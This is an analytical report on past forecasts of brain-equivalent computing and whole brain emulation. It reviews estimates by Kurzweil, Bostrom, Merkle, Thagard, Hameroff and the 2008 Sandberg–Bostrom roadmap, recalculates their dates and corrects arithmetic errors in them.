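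Kurzweil's reply in 2000 implies that computing power grows tenfold about every 2.9 years. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 6.4 years for commodity machines, and at that rate, misjudging the brain's computing needs by a factor of a billion would shift the forecast by 58 years (own calculation). Kurzweil could therefore accept a large error about the brain only because he was so confident that hardware would improve quickly.

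### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045, for what he calls the Singularity, a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. It rests on the computing power of all human brains together, not of one. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from passages in the book:

1. Ten billion people with brains of 10¹⁶ calculations per second make a total of 10²⁶.
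2. By about 2030 the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so each year's spending will add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, as much as all of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's spending will add a billion times humanity's total.

Kurzweil put the Singularity at the fourth step because he thought the third wouldn't yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found no reason why the threshold should be a billion, or why doubling the world's intelligence every year in the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive. Kurzweil's argument also compares a year's production of computers with the existing stock of brains, though this is a minor flaw if computers last only a few years.

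This threshold affects the date more than the brain estimate does. If Kurzweil had used his uploading figure of 10¹⁹, humanity's total would have been 10²⁹ and, by his own conversion, the date would have moved by at most eight years. If he had required computers only to match humanity, the date would have been in the early 2030s, more than a decade earlier.

The hardware figures are also hard to reconcile. Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 requires a tenfold improvement every 1.4 years, far faster than the trend behind Kurzweil's other dates. He mentioned that special-purpose chips and idle machines might raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10²⁰. From 10²⁰, the required rate is a tenfold improvement every 2.2 years, close to the rate in his 2005 reply to doubters (own calculation). The 2045 date seems to need the higher starting point, although the third step uses the lower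 one.

As for software, Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, because the resolution of scanning tools and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year. AI Impacts objects that he never estimated how many years this growth would take or compared it with the growth of hardware. Such an estimate matters because even exponential growth can take a long time if it starts from a low enough level.

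### Bostrom's two levels

Kurzweil's two brain estimates are for different goals, so they don't isolate the effect of the level of detail. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated when a single goal, human-level AI, would be reached under two assumed levels of neural detail, using the same starting machine and the same two hardware trends for both.

For his upper estimate he assumed that programmers would have to simulate every neuron individually:

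10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He didn't explain why processing one bit should take one operation. He said that the true value couldn't be much higher and might be much lower, because neurons often fire together in large groups so that their signal stands out from the noise. For his lower estimate he took Moravec's 10¹⁴, which treats neurons in groups of about 1,000.

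Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

| Speed required | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Effect of the doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ (groups of neurons) | 2004 | 2008 | 4 years |
| 10¹⁷ (single neurons) | 2015 | 2024 | 9 years |
| **Effect of the level** | **11 years** | **16 years** | |

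The dates are Bostrom's, and the differences between them are this report's calculations. Simulating single neurons instead of groups delays the date by 11 or 16 years, while slower hardware progress delays it by four or nine. Each delay varies because slower progress makes each tenfold increase in computing power take longer. Averaged over the two cases, the level of detail accounts for 13.5 of the 20 years between the earliest and latest dates, or about two-thirds. Bostrom's dates are slightly rough. Doubling computing power exactly from the 1997 machine gives 2004, 2007, 2014 and 2022, which reduces the effect of the level of detail to ten or 15 years but leaves its share about the same.

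All four dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom thought that AI researchers might wait up to another decade to get a machine that fast, depending on funding. At the faster doubling time, this delay could therefore affect the forecast nearly as much as the assumed level of neural detail.

For the software, Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about 15 years, until 2012, to learn enough of the brain's basic principles for programmers to use them. He was hopeful because the cortex seems to organize itself. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. If experience forms most of the cortex's connections, neuroscientists have less inborn structure to discover. Bostrom thought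 the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules.

This guess reduces the effect of the assumed level of neural detail. AI needs both the hardware and the knowledge of neuroscience, so its date is the later of the two. With the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware is ready by 2008 at the latest, but the neuroscience isn't ready until 2012. With the higher estimate, the hardware arrives last, in 2015 or 2024. The level of detail therefore changes the date of AI by 3 or 12 years, compared with 11 or 16 if only hardware mattered (own calculation).

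The lower estimate also may not apply to the first human-level AI. Bostrom expected that anyone who could simulate neurons well enough to rebuild a brain would soon learn to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that needed less computing power. But he conceded that this might require a working model of the whole brain first, in which case human-level AI would already exist. A forecast that assumes the brain is copied from the bottom up would then have to use the higher estimate. Moravec could avoid this problem because he expected programmers to write the more efficient modules directly, as he had done for vision.

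Hardware reached Bostrom's lower target on time. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the record had doubled about every 12.6 months since 1997 (own calculation). He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The postscript also estimated that a more detailed simulation of neurons would need 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

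In March 2008 he added that the paper had set out "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, but that one could also make a case against it. All things considered, he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033. His dates were for hardware, and he never meant them as his overall forecast for AI.

### An energy limit on nerve impulses

Estimates based on synapse counts depend on an assumed firing rate, but the brain's energy supply limits how high that rate can be. Merkle calculated this limit in the same 1989 article that gave his retina-based estimate, which was similar to Moravec's.

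1. Many axons have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and a nerve impulse jumps from gap to gap.
2. The membrane stores charge, like a capacitor. A small gap has a capacitance of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads, and the insulated stretch beside it adds twice as much, for a total of 9 × 10⁻¹³.
3. The effective voltage on the sodium ions is 0.11 volts. The resting voltage across the membrane supplies 0.06 of this, and the higher concentration of sodium outside the cell is equivalent to another 0.05.
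4. An impulse discharges this capacitor, and the cell has to recharge it. The energy is ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage, so moving an impulse one millimetre costs ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.
5. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which Merkle allowed 10 for useful signalling. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules gives 2 × 10¹⁵.

The brain's impulses can therefore travel a combined distance of at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres per second. To convert this into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses along a signal's path. A person recognizes an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses with a delay of one millisecond each, and the signal probably travels about 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so the limit is also about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. The conversion is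 crude, but Merkle thought the limit on impulses was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

The estimates based on synapse counts all exceed this limit. At Merkle's figure for the energy per impulse, his own count of 10¹⁵ synapses at ten impulses per second would use 50 watts. Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ signals per second would use 100 watts, and Bostrom's 5 × 10¹⁶, before he multiplied by five bits per signal, would use 250 watts (own calculation).

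In 2020, Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues drew up an energy budget in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, using three-dimensional reconstructions of 749 neurons and the cortex's glucose consumption. By their figures, each spike uses 28 × 10⁻¹² joules, including the upkeep of the cells between spikes. A cortical neuron receives 271 × 10⁻¹² watts, enough for about ten spikes per second. Since such a neuron forms 7,000 to 8,000 synapses, the whole cortex could handle about 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second (own calculation). This agrees well with Merkle's limit, which was derived by a different method.

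The energy limit makes average firing rates of 100 or 200 per second very implausible, but it doesn't limit how much computation each arriving spike represents. Kurzweil could lower his firing rate a hundredfold, keep his 1,000 calculations per signal, and still estimate 10¹⁷ calculations per second.

Merkle published no date. He wrote that hardware more powerful than the brain would come "soon", and mentioned a machine that IBM planned to finish in 1991 with a speed of 10¹² FLOP/s. When a reader asked what his number meant, Merkle replied on an internet newsgroup in June 1989 that such hardware was coming in the "not-too-distant future". He agreed that the hardware would also need software. He suggested working out what small pieces of the brain do, copying their functions, and connecting the copies in the brain's pattern, even if nobody understood that pattern.

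### Counting proteins and microtubules

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) argued that forecasters had been counting the wrong parts of the brain. He pointed out that proteins can act as switches, for example when an enzyme attaches a phosphate group to them, and that a typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules. If each protein molecule counts as a small processor, the brain has vastly more processors than neurons.

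Thagard multiplied a billion proteins by 100 billion neurons and wrote the result as 10¹⁷, but 10⁹ × 10¹¹ is 10²⁰. He then accounted for hormones, through which one neuron can influence many distant ones. He didn't know how many, so he assumed a million. Multiplying 10¹⁷ by 10⁶ gave his estimate of 10²³ calculations per second. Correcting the first product raises the estimate to 10²⁶ (own calculation).

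The more serious problem is that a million is a number of connections, and the calculation leaves out how often a protein switches. Because the result has no unit of time, it isn't really a speed. Thagard acknowledged the guesswork and conceded that it might not be legitimate to count every protein as a processor.

In a lecture at a nanotechnology workshop, the physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) estimated the brain's computing capacity from the microtubules inside neurons. He put the capacity of one microtubule at 100 kilobytes and that of all the microtubules in a neuron at one gigabyte. A brain with ten billion neurons would then hold 10¹⁹ bytes. If these change state about once per nanosecond, the brain performs 10²⁸ operations per second, an estimate he called conservative.

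Stuart Hameroff of the University of Arizona made a similar calculation in an interview, *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, using tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules. He counted 10⁸ tubulins per neuron, each switching 10⁷ times per second. This gives 10¹⁵ operations per second for one neuron, half of Merkle's limit for synaptic operations in the entire brain. The total for all the brain's neurons is 10²⁶, though The New Atlantis (2009) gives 10²⁵ in its report on a talk about the same model at that year's Singularity Summit.

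The hundredfold gap between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ comes from the assumed switching time. Tuszynski assumed ten times as many units per neuron but a tenth as many neurons, so those differences cancel, but he also assumed a switch every nanosecond instead of every 100 nanoseconds (own calculation). Both men were modelling the same structure, so at this level of detail, uncertainty about the switching rate alone can change the result by as much as the gap between Moravec's estimate and Kurzweil's.

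Thagard, Tuszynski and Hameroff did not attach dates to these numbers. Thagard concluded only that computers were "much farther away" from matching the brain than Kurzweil and Moravec thought, and he acknowledged that 10²³ was still below the speed Kurzweil expected by 2060. Combining these counts with Kurzweil's hardware trend would move his date of 2019 as follows (own calculation, at 2.9 years per factor of ten).

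| Count | Operations per second | Delay | Date for a $1,000 computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thagard, as published | 10²³ | 19 years | 2038 |
| Hameroff, or Thagard corrected | 10²⁶ | 28 years | 2047 |
| Tuszynski | 10²⁸ | 34 years | 2053 |

Even the largest count, half a trillion times Kurzweil's, delays his date by only about a third of a century. The delay would be much longer if hardware improved more slowly, so molecular computation undermines a forecast mainly when the forecaster also doubts the hardware trend.

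Hameroff's deeper disagreement with Kurzweil was about whether computation alone could explain conscious experience, not about speed. According to Singularity Weblog, Hameroff's 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* ended with a vision of downloading human consciousness into large arrays of microtubules. He later decided that no amount of computation in the brain could by itself explain conscious experience. In the early 1990s, he and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum computation in microtubules, a theory known as Orch OR.

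If they are right, making an ordinary computer faster will never make it conscious. The theory therefore does not imply a later date for AI, and it bears on a forecast only if a machine must be conscious to do what people do. It is also separate from the count of 10²⁶, which could be right even if Orch OR is false and would hardly matter if Orch OR were true. Science 2.0's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Expectations* treats the two arguments as one, and takes a review by Penrose and Hameroff to suggest that computers may be far from the brain's power in both quantity and kind.

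### The dispute over molecular computation

Thagard's argument that chemistry matters is stronger than his calculations, because a purely electrical model leaves out the chemical signaling between neurons. Signals at some synapses act within two milliseconds, while signals at others start chemical reactions that take seconds. Neurons also release small proteins outside their synapses, and the effects can last hours or days. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads between neurons that aren't connected by a synapse.

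Thagard also argued that these chemicals affect thought as well as mood. He admitted that there was little direct evidence tying problem solving to particular transmitters, so he argued that they affect emotion, which in turn affects thought. Drugs such as Prozac treat depression by keeping certain transmitters available for longer. People with damage to the links between the brain's emotional and cognitive areas make poor decisions, although their verbal and mathematical abilities are intact. In one experiment, they had trouble learning a card game that other people mastered unconsciously.

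This is good evidence that a model of a person's mind needs some chemistry, but much weaker evidence that it must represent individual molecules. Prozac changes the amount of a transmitter across large parts of the brain, and its effects can be explained without knowing where each molecule is. Kurzweil likewise said that the overall level of a hormone matters, not the position of each molecule. Bostrom thought the balance of transmitters was crucial to a working brain but contained very little information compared with the pattern of synapses.

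The long timescales that Thagard cited as a sign of the brain's complexity make its chemistry easier to simulate, because slow processes need fewer updates per second. Suppose a model tracks the concentrations of 200 chemical species at each of 10¹⁵ synapses and updates each concentration once per second with a single operation. It would need 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about the same as Bostrom's upper estimate and half a million times less than Thagard's 10²³ (own calculation). More realistic chemistry would need more operations per update and shorter time steps for the fastest reactions.

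Redundancy is another reason to expect a lower figure. If thousands of copies of a protein do the same thing, one number can represent them all. Kurzweil (2007), in *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, went further and said that whole regions such as the cerebellum are simpler to model than a single neuron. That would be an example of scale separation, but a few successful models of regions can't show that it holds throughout the brain. If a synapse has only a few copies of a protein, chance events may matter and an average may not be enough.

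A more basic objection is that microtubules may not process signals at all. An interviewer for the Brain Preservation Foundation described the conventional view that they help cells divide, organize the cell's interior and move materials around it. The case that they also process signals comes partly from simulations. *Transitions in Microtubule C-termini conformations as a possible Dendritic signaling phenomenon* (Priel, Tuszynski and Woolf, 2005) modelled the short tails that stick out from each tubulin and proposed that changes in the tails' position might transmit signals within dendrites.

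Georgiev and Glazebrook (2007), in *Conformational Dynamics and Thermal Cones of C-terminal Tubulin Tails in Neuronal Microtubules*, tested this idea against thermal noise. In their analysis, the interaction between neighbouring tails is eight orders of magnitude weaker than the energy of random thermal motion, and ions in the cell fluid block a tail's electric field within about 0.8 nanometres. A disturbance at one tail therefore can't travel along the microtubule as a wave. They thought it more likely that the neuron's electrical activity acts on the tails and so helps to control transport within the cell. If so, the tails switch in response to the neuron's signals and don't pass on signals of their own. This argument applies to only one of the proposed mechanisms, but it shows how a structure can change state billions of times per second without computing anything.

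Physics also limits molecular computing as a whole. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the human cortex could perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ logical operations per second if each used no more than this minimum energy. Dividing the 3.7 watts left after cell upkeep by the Landauer limit gives the same figure (own calculation).

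Their result is a ceiling, and reaching it would take near-perfect efficiency. They allow for molecular computation in principle, proposing that single protons moving inside ion channels could serve as the elementary operations. The microtubule counts are still far above the ceiling. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that the brain runs on about ten watts. At the Landauer limit, Thagard's 10²³ operations per second would release 300 watts of heat, Hameroff's 10²⁶ would release 300 kilowatts and Tuszynski's 10²⁸ would release 30 megawatts (own calculation).

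The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible process can in principle use less energy, so a defender of the microtubule counts could say that most of the switching is reversible. But a molecule that flips back and forth without leaving a lasting record seems to contribute little to thought, so the defender would have to explain how the results reach the rest of the neuron.

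The quantum version of the theory faces a further difficulty, because a quantum computation works only while its parts are isolated enough to keep their joint state. Contact with the surroundings destroys this state, a process called decoherence, and the inside of a neuron is warm, wet and crowded. Penrose and Hameroff therefore need a mechanism that protects microtubules long enough to influence the neuron's firing. Bostrom considered the idea implausible and set it aside without arguing the point. Hameroff's and Tuszynski's counts are of ordinary switching, for which the relevant problems are thermal noise and heat rather than decoherence.

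None of these objections puts an upper limit on the computing power an emulation might need. The Landauer limit restricts how much computing a brain can do, but it doesn't restrict how many steps a computer needs to imitate one. A programmer who doesn't know which molecular details matter might have to simulate all of them, including random motion that contributes nothing to thought. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for the molecular levels, which go up to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, are for the computing power that such a simulation would need.

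## The 2008 roadmap: one calculation repeated at eight levels of detail

Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about the brain, but they also assumed different machines and trends, so comparing their dates can't isolate the effect of the level of detail. Bostrom came closer in a 1998 paper, where he dated two levels using the same two trends. Ten years later Sandberg and Bostrom did the same for eight levels, which makes their roadmap the best test among the early forecasts of how much the level matters. Their dates are the earliest at which hardware could emulate a human brain in real time, assuming Moore's law continues unchanged.

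### From items to dates

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom used the speed formula from the first section to calculate how fast a computer would need to be. They then estimated when computers would reach that speed, using two hardware trends, one for supercomputers and one for commodity machines, with a stated budget of $1 million. The table gives their figures as printed.

| Level | Items computed | FLOPs per item | Steps per second | Speed required (FLOP/s) | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
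| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ per millisecond | 10⁴ | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
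| 8. Protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9. Location of complexes | 10²¹ states | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The 2008 roadmap gives no computing speeds for levels 1, 2 and 11. For level 2, for instance, it lists 100,000 brain regions and 10 million connections, but has a question mark for the computing each one requires.

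From level 3 to level 10, the required speed rises by 28 orders of magnitude. Shorter time steps account for 13 of these, a larger number of items for 12, and more operations per item for three (own calculation). Most of the 13 come from the last row, where a model that follows individual molecules has to update their positions 10¹⁵ times per second.

The 1,000 FLOPs per item at the chemical levels look like a placeholder. The figure is close to the 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley model of ion channels, but Sandberg and Bostrom also applied it to every chemical concentration, 10,000 times a second. Elsewhere they note that the body's metabolites mostly change over seconds or longer, and gene expression over minutes to hours. If each of the 10¹⁸ concentrations at level 6 needed 10 FLOPs per update and 1,000 updates a second, the total would be 10²² FLOPs per second, a thousandth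 of the printed figure, and the date would come 11 or 19 years earlier (own calculation).

Level 4 has a similar problem, since the table's figure is based on updating all 10¹⁵ connections every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. The roadmap also contains a formula for the computing power needed by simulators that update each neuron at every step but each connection only when a spike arrives. With 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 connections each, one spike per second and 10 FLOPs per update, that comes to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (own calculation). Connections whose state changes between spikes would need more. Other authors' estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom assigned to level 4 range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ operations or bits per second, so estimates vary widely even within one level.

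### A missing factor of 100

The dates follow from the formula in the first section. For commodity machines, Sandberg and Bostrom started from 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007 and assumed a tenfold increase every 6.36 years. They had measured a tenfold increase every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar, but lengthened the interval because FLOP/s had grown a little more slowly than MIPS. Level 5 requires 4.3 × 10⁹ times the computing power that a million dollars bought in 2007. That is 9.63 orders of magnitude, which at 6.36 years each gives a date of 2068. The same calculation reproduces all eight commodity dates.

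The supercomputer dates don't fit a budget of $1 million. They start from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that cost about $100 million and reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, or 10.26 million FLOP/s per dollar. With a decade time of 3.7 years, a $1 million machine should reach level 5 in 2041, not 2033. All eight printed dates fit the formula only if the budget is $100 million (own calculation). The level 3 entry reflects this budget, since Roadrunner itself was the machine with the necessary speed in 2008. For a budget of $1 million, every date in the column should be 7.4 years later.

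The mistake also affects the advice to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates and 19.1 from the commodity dates for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend. That would put level 3 on the supercomputer trend in 1997, when the world's fastest machine was several hundred times too slow. If the supercomputer column already assumes $100 million, a billion dollars brings its dates forward by only 3.7 years.

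### Errors in the required speeds

Two of the required speeds also look wrong. At level 4, 10¹⁵ connections times 10 FLOPs times 1,000 steps is 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. Correcting this delays the date by the time a tenfold improvement takes, which is 3.7 or 6.4 years.

At level 5, each compartment requires 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond. That figure already includes every time step in the millisecond, so it should be multiplied by 1,000 milliseconds per second, not 10,000 steps per second. This gives 10²¹ instead of 10²² and makes the date 3.7 or 6.4 years earlier. The printed 10²² would be right if the 1,000 FLOPs were per step, but the roadmap labels them per millisecond.

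The roadmap's appendix supports the lower figure once another error is corrected. Its table of published brain estimates ends with an unattributed calculation for the same kind of model, with 10¹¹ neurons of 10,000 compartments each and 1,200 FLOPs per compartment. The printed total is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the 1,200 FLOPs are again per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The two printed figures for this model differ by a factor of about 8,000, but they agree after correction. An emulation date based on the appendix's printed total would be 11 or 19 years too early.

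The memory figure in the same row, 10²⁸ bits, is too large by a factor of 10¹¹, apparently because the calculation multiplied by the number of neurons twice. At 14 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ compartments, the total should be about 10¹⁷ bits. With memory per dollar improving tenfold every 4.8 years, the error would delay a forecast based on this figure by 53 years, although nobody seems to have made one.

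The next table applies the corrections to levels 3 to 6, with a true budget of $1 million in both columns. The figures are this report's own calculations and drop fractions of a year, as the roadmap does.

| Level | Corrected speed (FLOP/s) | Supercomputer trend: printed → corrected | Commodity trend: printed → corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 → 2015 | 2023 → 2023 |
| 4 | 10¹⁹ | 2019 → 2030 | 2042 → 2049 |
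| 5 | 10²¹ | 2033 → 2037 | 2068 → 2061 |
| 6 | 10²⁵ | 2044 → 2052 | 2087 → 2087 |

The largest change is the 11-year delay at level 4 on the supercomputer trend, about two-thirds of which comes from the budget. Correcting the printed table roughly halves the effect of the choice between levels 4 and 5 on the date, from 14 or 26 years to 7 or 12.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century. The corrected supercomputer date falls well before then. On the commodity trend, emulation by then would require a larger budget, and a billion dollars would bring the corrected date forward to 2042.

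Grace repeated the errors in later work by using the printed speeds for levels 4 to 6. She estimated when renting that much computing would cost no more than hiring a person at $100 an hour. At 2015 prices, the three levels cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Assuming the price fell tenfold every four years, they would reach $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055. The corrected speeds would change the first two dates to 2031 and 2039 (own calculation). Because she used the same trend for all three levels, the 28-year spread in her dates comes entirely from the choice of level.

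### Which trend did better?

Later prices give some idea of which column is more accurate. Grace put the cost of computing in 2015 at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or 333 million FLOP/s per dollar. The supercomputer formula gives 800 million for that year and the commodity formula 42 million. For 2020, Carlsmith cites the V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and costs about $10,000. That is about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, which is within a factor of two of the supercomputer formula's figure and about 40 times the commodity formula's (own calculation).

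The V100 is only a chip, but Carlsmith also cites a complete machine, the Fugaku supercomputer, which performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost roughly $1 billion including development. That is 25 times fewer FLOP/s per dollar than the V100 and close to the commodity formula. The faster trend, named after supercomputers, has described chip prices fairly well but was too optimistic about supercomputers themselves.

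Neither trend can continue forever. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study that expected heat to become the main obstacle for massively parallel computers, with performance levelling off between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. It estimated that each dollar spent per year could eventually buy 5 to 8 trillion FLOP/s. If progress stopped there, the corrected level 4 would cost $1.3 to $2 million a year and level 5 $130 to $200 million, but level 6 would cost more than a trillion dollars a year (own calculation). The level of detail would then determine whether emulation ever becomes affordable, not just when. Sandberg and Bostrom thought new technologies would probably overcome such limits, and they listed several candidates, including reversible logic, which wastes less heat.

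### What the workshop participants thought

Most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two suggested that elements of levels 8 and 9 would be needed at first, but they thought most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. The roadmap's dates are for the first emulation, so they depend on the level of detail needed at first.

Sandberg and Bostrom name 13 participants, including Fiala, Merkle and Hanson. Bruce McCormick had worked on a microscope that slices and images brain tissue in a single step, and Robert Freitas was interested in scanning living brains with medical nanotechnology. Four of the 13 had already estimated the brain's speed or memory. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many participants answered the poll.

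The case for going beyond level 3 is that the timing of individual spikes may matter, and average firing rates leave it out. People recognize images faster than the brain could average over enough spikes, and some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two cells fired first, with a precision of less than five milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the evidence incomplete and thought it safer to assume that timing matters. On the corrected figures, that assumption raises the computing requirement by four orders of magnitude, which adds 15 to 25 years to the forecast.

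The case for level 5 is that signals interact in a neuron's dendrites in ways that don't simply add up, so parts of one neuron can act as small networks. A model that treats the cell as a single point would miss this. However, a review cited in the roadmap found that models with only a few compartments can do most of the computation known to matter biologically, with the possible exception of some of these dendritic effects. If ten compartments per neuron were enough instead of 10,000, simulating them would take a thousandth of the computation. Izhikevich's neuron model reduces computation in another way, by leaving out the ion channels.

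The argument for level 6 and beyond starts with learning. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new long-term memories. They thought it very likely that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of the changes that experimenters observe, but they didn't know whether the full chain of chemical reactions was necessary. When a synapse has only a few copies of a molecule, chance affects how it behaves, so proteins probably have to assemble into complexes for the synapse to work reliably. That could be a reason to go to level 8 or 9, but they suggested that modeling only the statistics of the complexes might be enough.

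Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or higher to capture all the effects of ion channels, proteins and random synaptic transmission on computation. Others thought individual properties required level 5. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how faithful the emulation had to be.

Someone who wants only to match the brain's function can use a less detailed level. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, and gave a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. On the corrected figures, that range runs from level 3 to level 5.

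Sandberg and Bostrom also rated 13 complications that might force them to add to their model. Those they rated likely or very likely, such as undiscovered neurotransmitters and short-term changes in synapses, would be minor additions. Including glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, could raise the memory requirement at least tenfold, but the processing requirement by much less, because glia work more slowly than neurons. Quantum computation would change the problem entirely, but they rated it very unlikely. A forecaster who chose the right level of detail but left out some of the biology is probably wrong by years rather than decades.

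### How much of the spread comes from the level

The printed table contains 16 dates, from 2008 to 2201. Their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is the sum of a part due to the level of detail, a part due to the hardware trend, and a remainder. The remainder arises because slower hardware progress widens the gaps between the dates for different levels. The calculation below is this report's own and covers the six dates at levels 4 to 6.

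1. The mean of the six dates is 2048.8, and their squared distances from it add up to 3,035.
2. Averaged over the two trends, the dates for levels 4, 5 and 6 are 2030.5, 2050.5 and 2065.5. Each average stands for two dates, so the level contributes 2 × (18.3² + 1.7² + 16.7²) ≈ 1,233, or 41%.
3. Averaged over the three levels, the dates for the two trends are 2032.0 and 2065.7. Each average stands for three dates, so the trend contributes 3 × (16.83² + 16.83²) ≈ 1,700, or 56%.
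4. The remaining 101, or 3%, belongs to the two in combination.

For all 16 dates, the same steps give a total of 35,300. The level contributes 25,603 of this and the trend 7,877. The table compares these results with some variations (own calculation, rounded).

| Dates included | Level | Trend | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels 3 to 10, as printed | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Levels 3 to 9, as printed | 60% | 36% | 4% |
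| Levels 4 to 6, as printed | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| Levels 3 to 10, corrected | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Levels 4 to 6, corrected | 46% | 50% | 3% |

Across all eight levels, the assumed level of detail affects the forecast dates more than the choice of hardware trend does, though a good part of that effect comes from the single-molecule model alone. Within the range that most workshop participants considered plausible, the choice of trend matters at least as much as the level. The corrections reduce the trend's share because the printed columns compared a $100 million supercomputer with $1 million worth of commodity machines, so part of the trend's apparent effect came from the difference in budget.

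These percentages describe a grid of scenarios, not probabilities. They weight every level equally, although hardly anyone at the workshop expected to need level 10. They would also change if the grid had different rows or columns. Sandberg (2014) later used a Monte Carlo model, which draws the uncertain quantities at random many times.

The grid also understates how uncertain the trend was. Sandberg and Bostrom found a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for a tenfold increase in MIPS per dollar. At level 5, this range moves the printed commodity date of 2068 to anywhere between 2045 and 2102. Replacing the two printed trends with the ends of this range reduces the level's share of the variance at levels 4 to 6 to about a third (own calculation).

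### Why the memory dates are earlier

The roadmap also gives dates for when $1 million would buy enough working memory to hold the emulation. At most levels, these are much earlier than the printed processing dates, as this comparison shows.

| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Memory date | Processing date, supercomputer trend | Processing date, commodity trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
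| 5 | 10,000 | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 9 | 10⁹ | 2043 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 2111 | 2201 |

The level of detail affects memory less than processing. Memory grows only with the number of items, because a computer stores each item once but has to process it thousands of times a second or more. Going from level 4 to level 6 takes about 125 times as much memory and delays the memory date by ten years. The printed processing requirement rises ten-million-fold between the same levels, which delays its date by 25 or 45 years.

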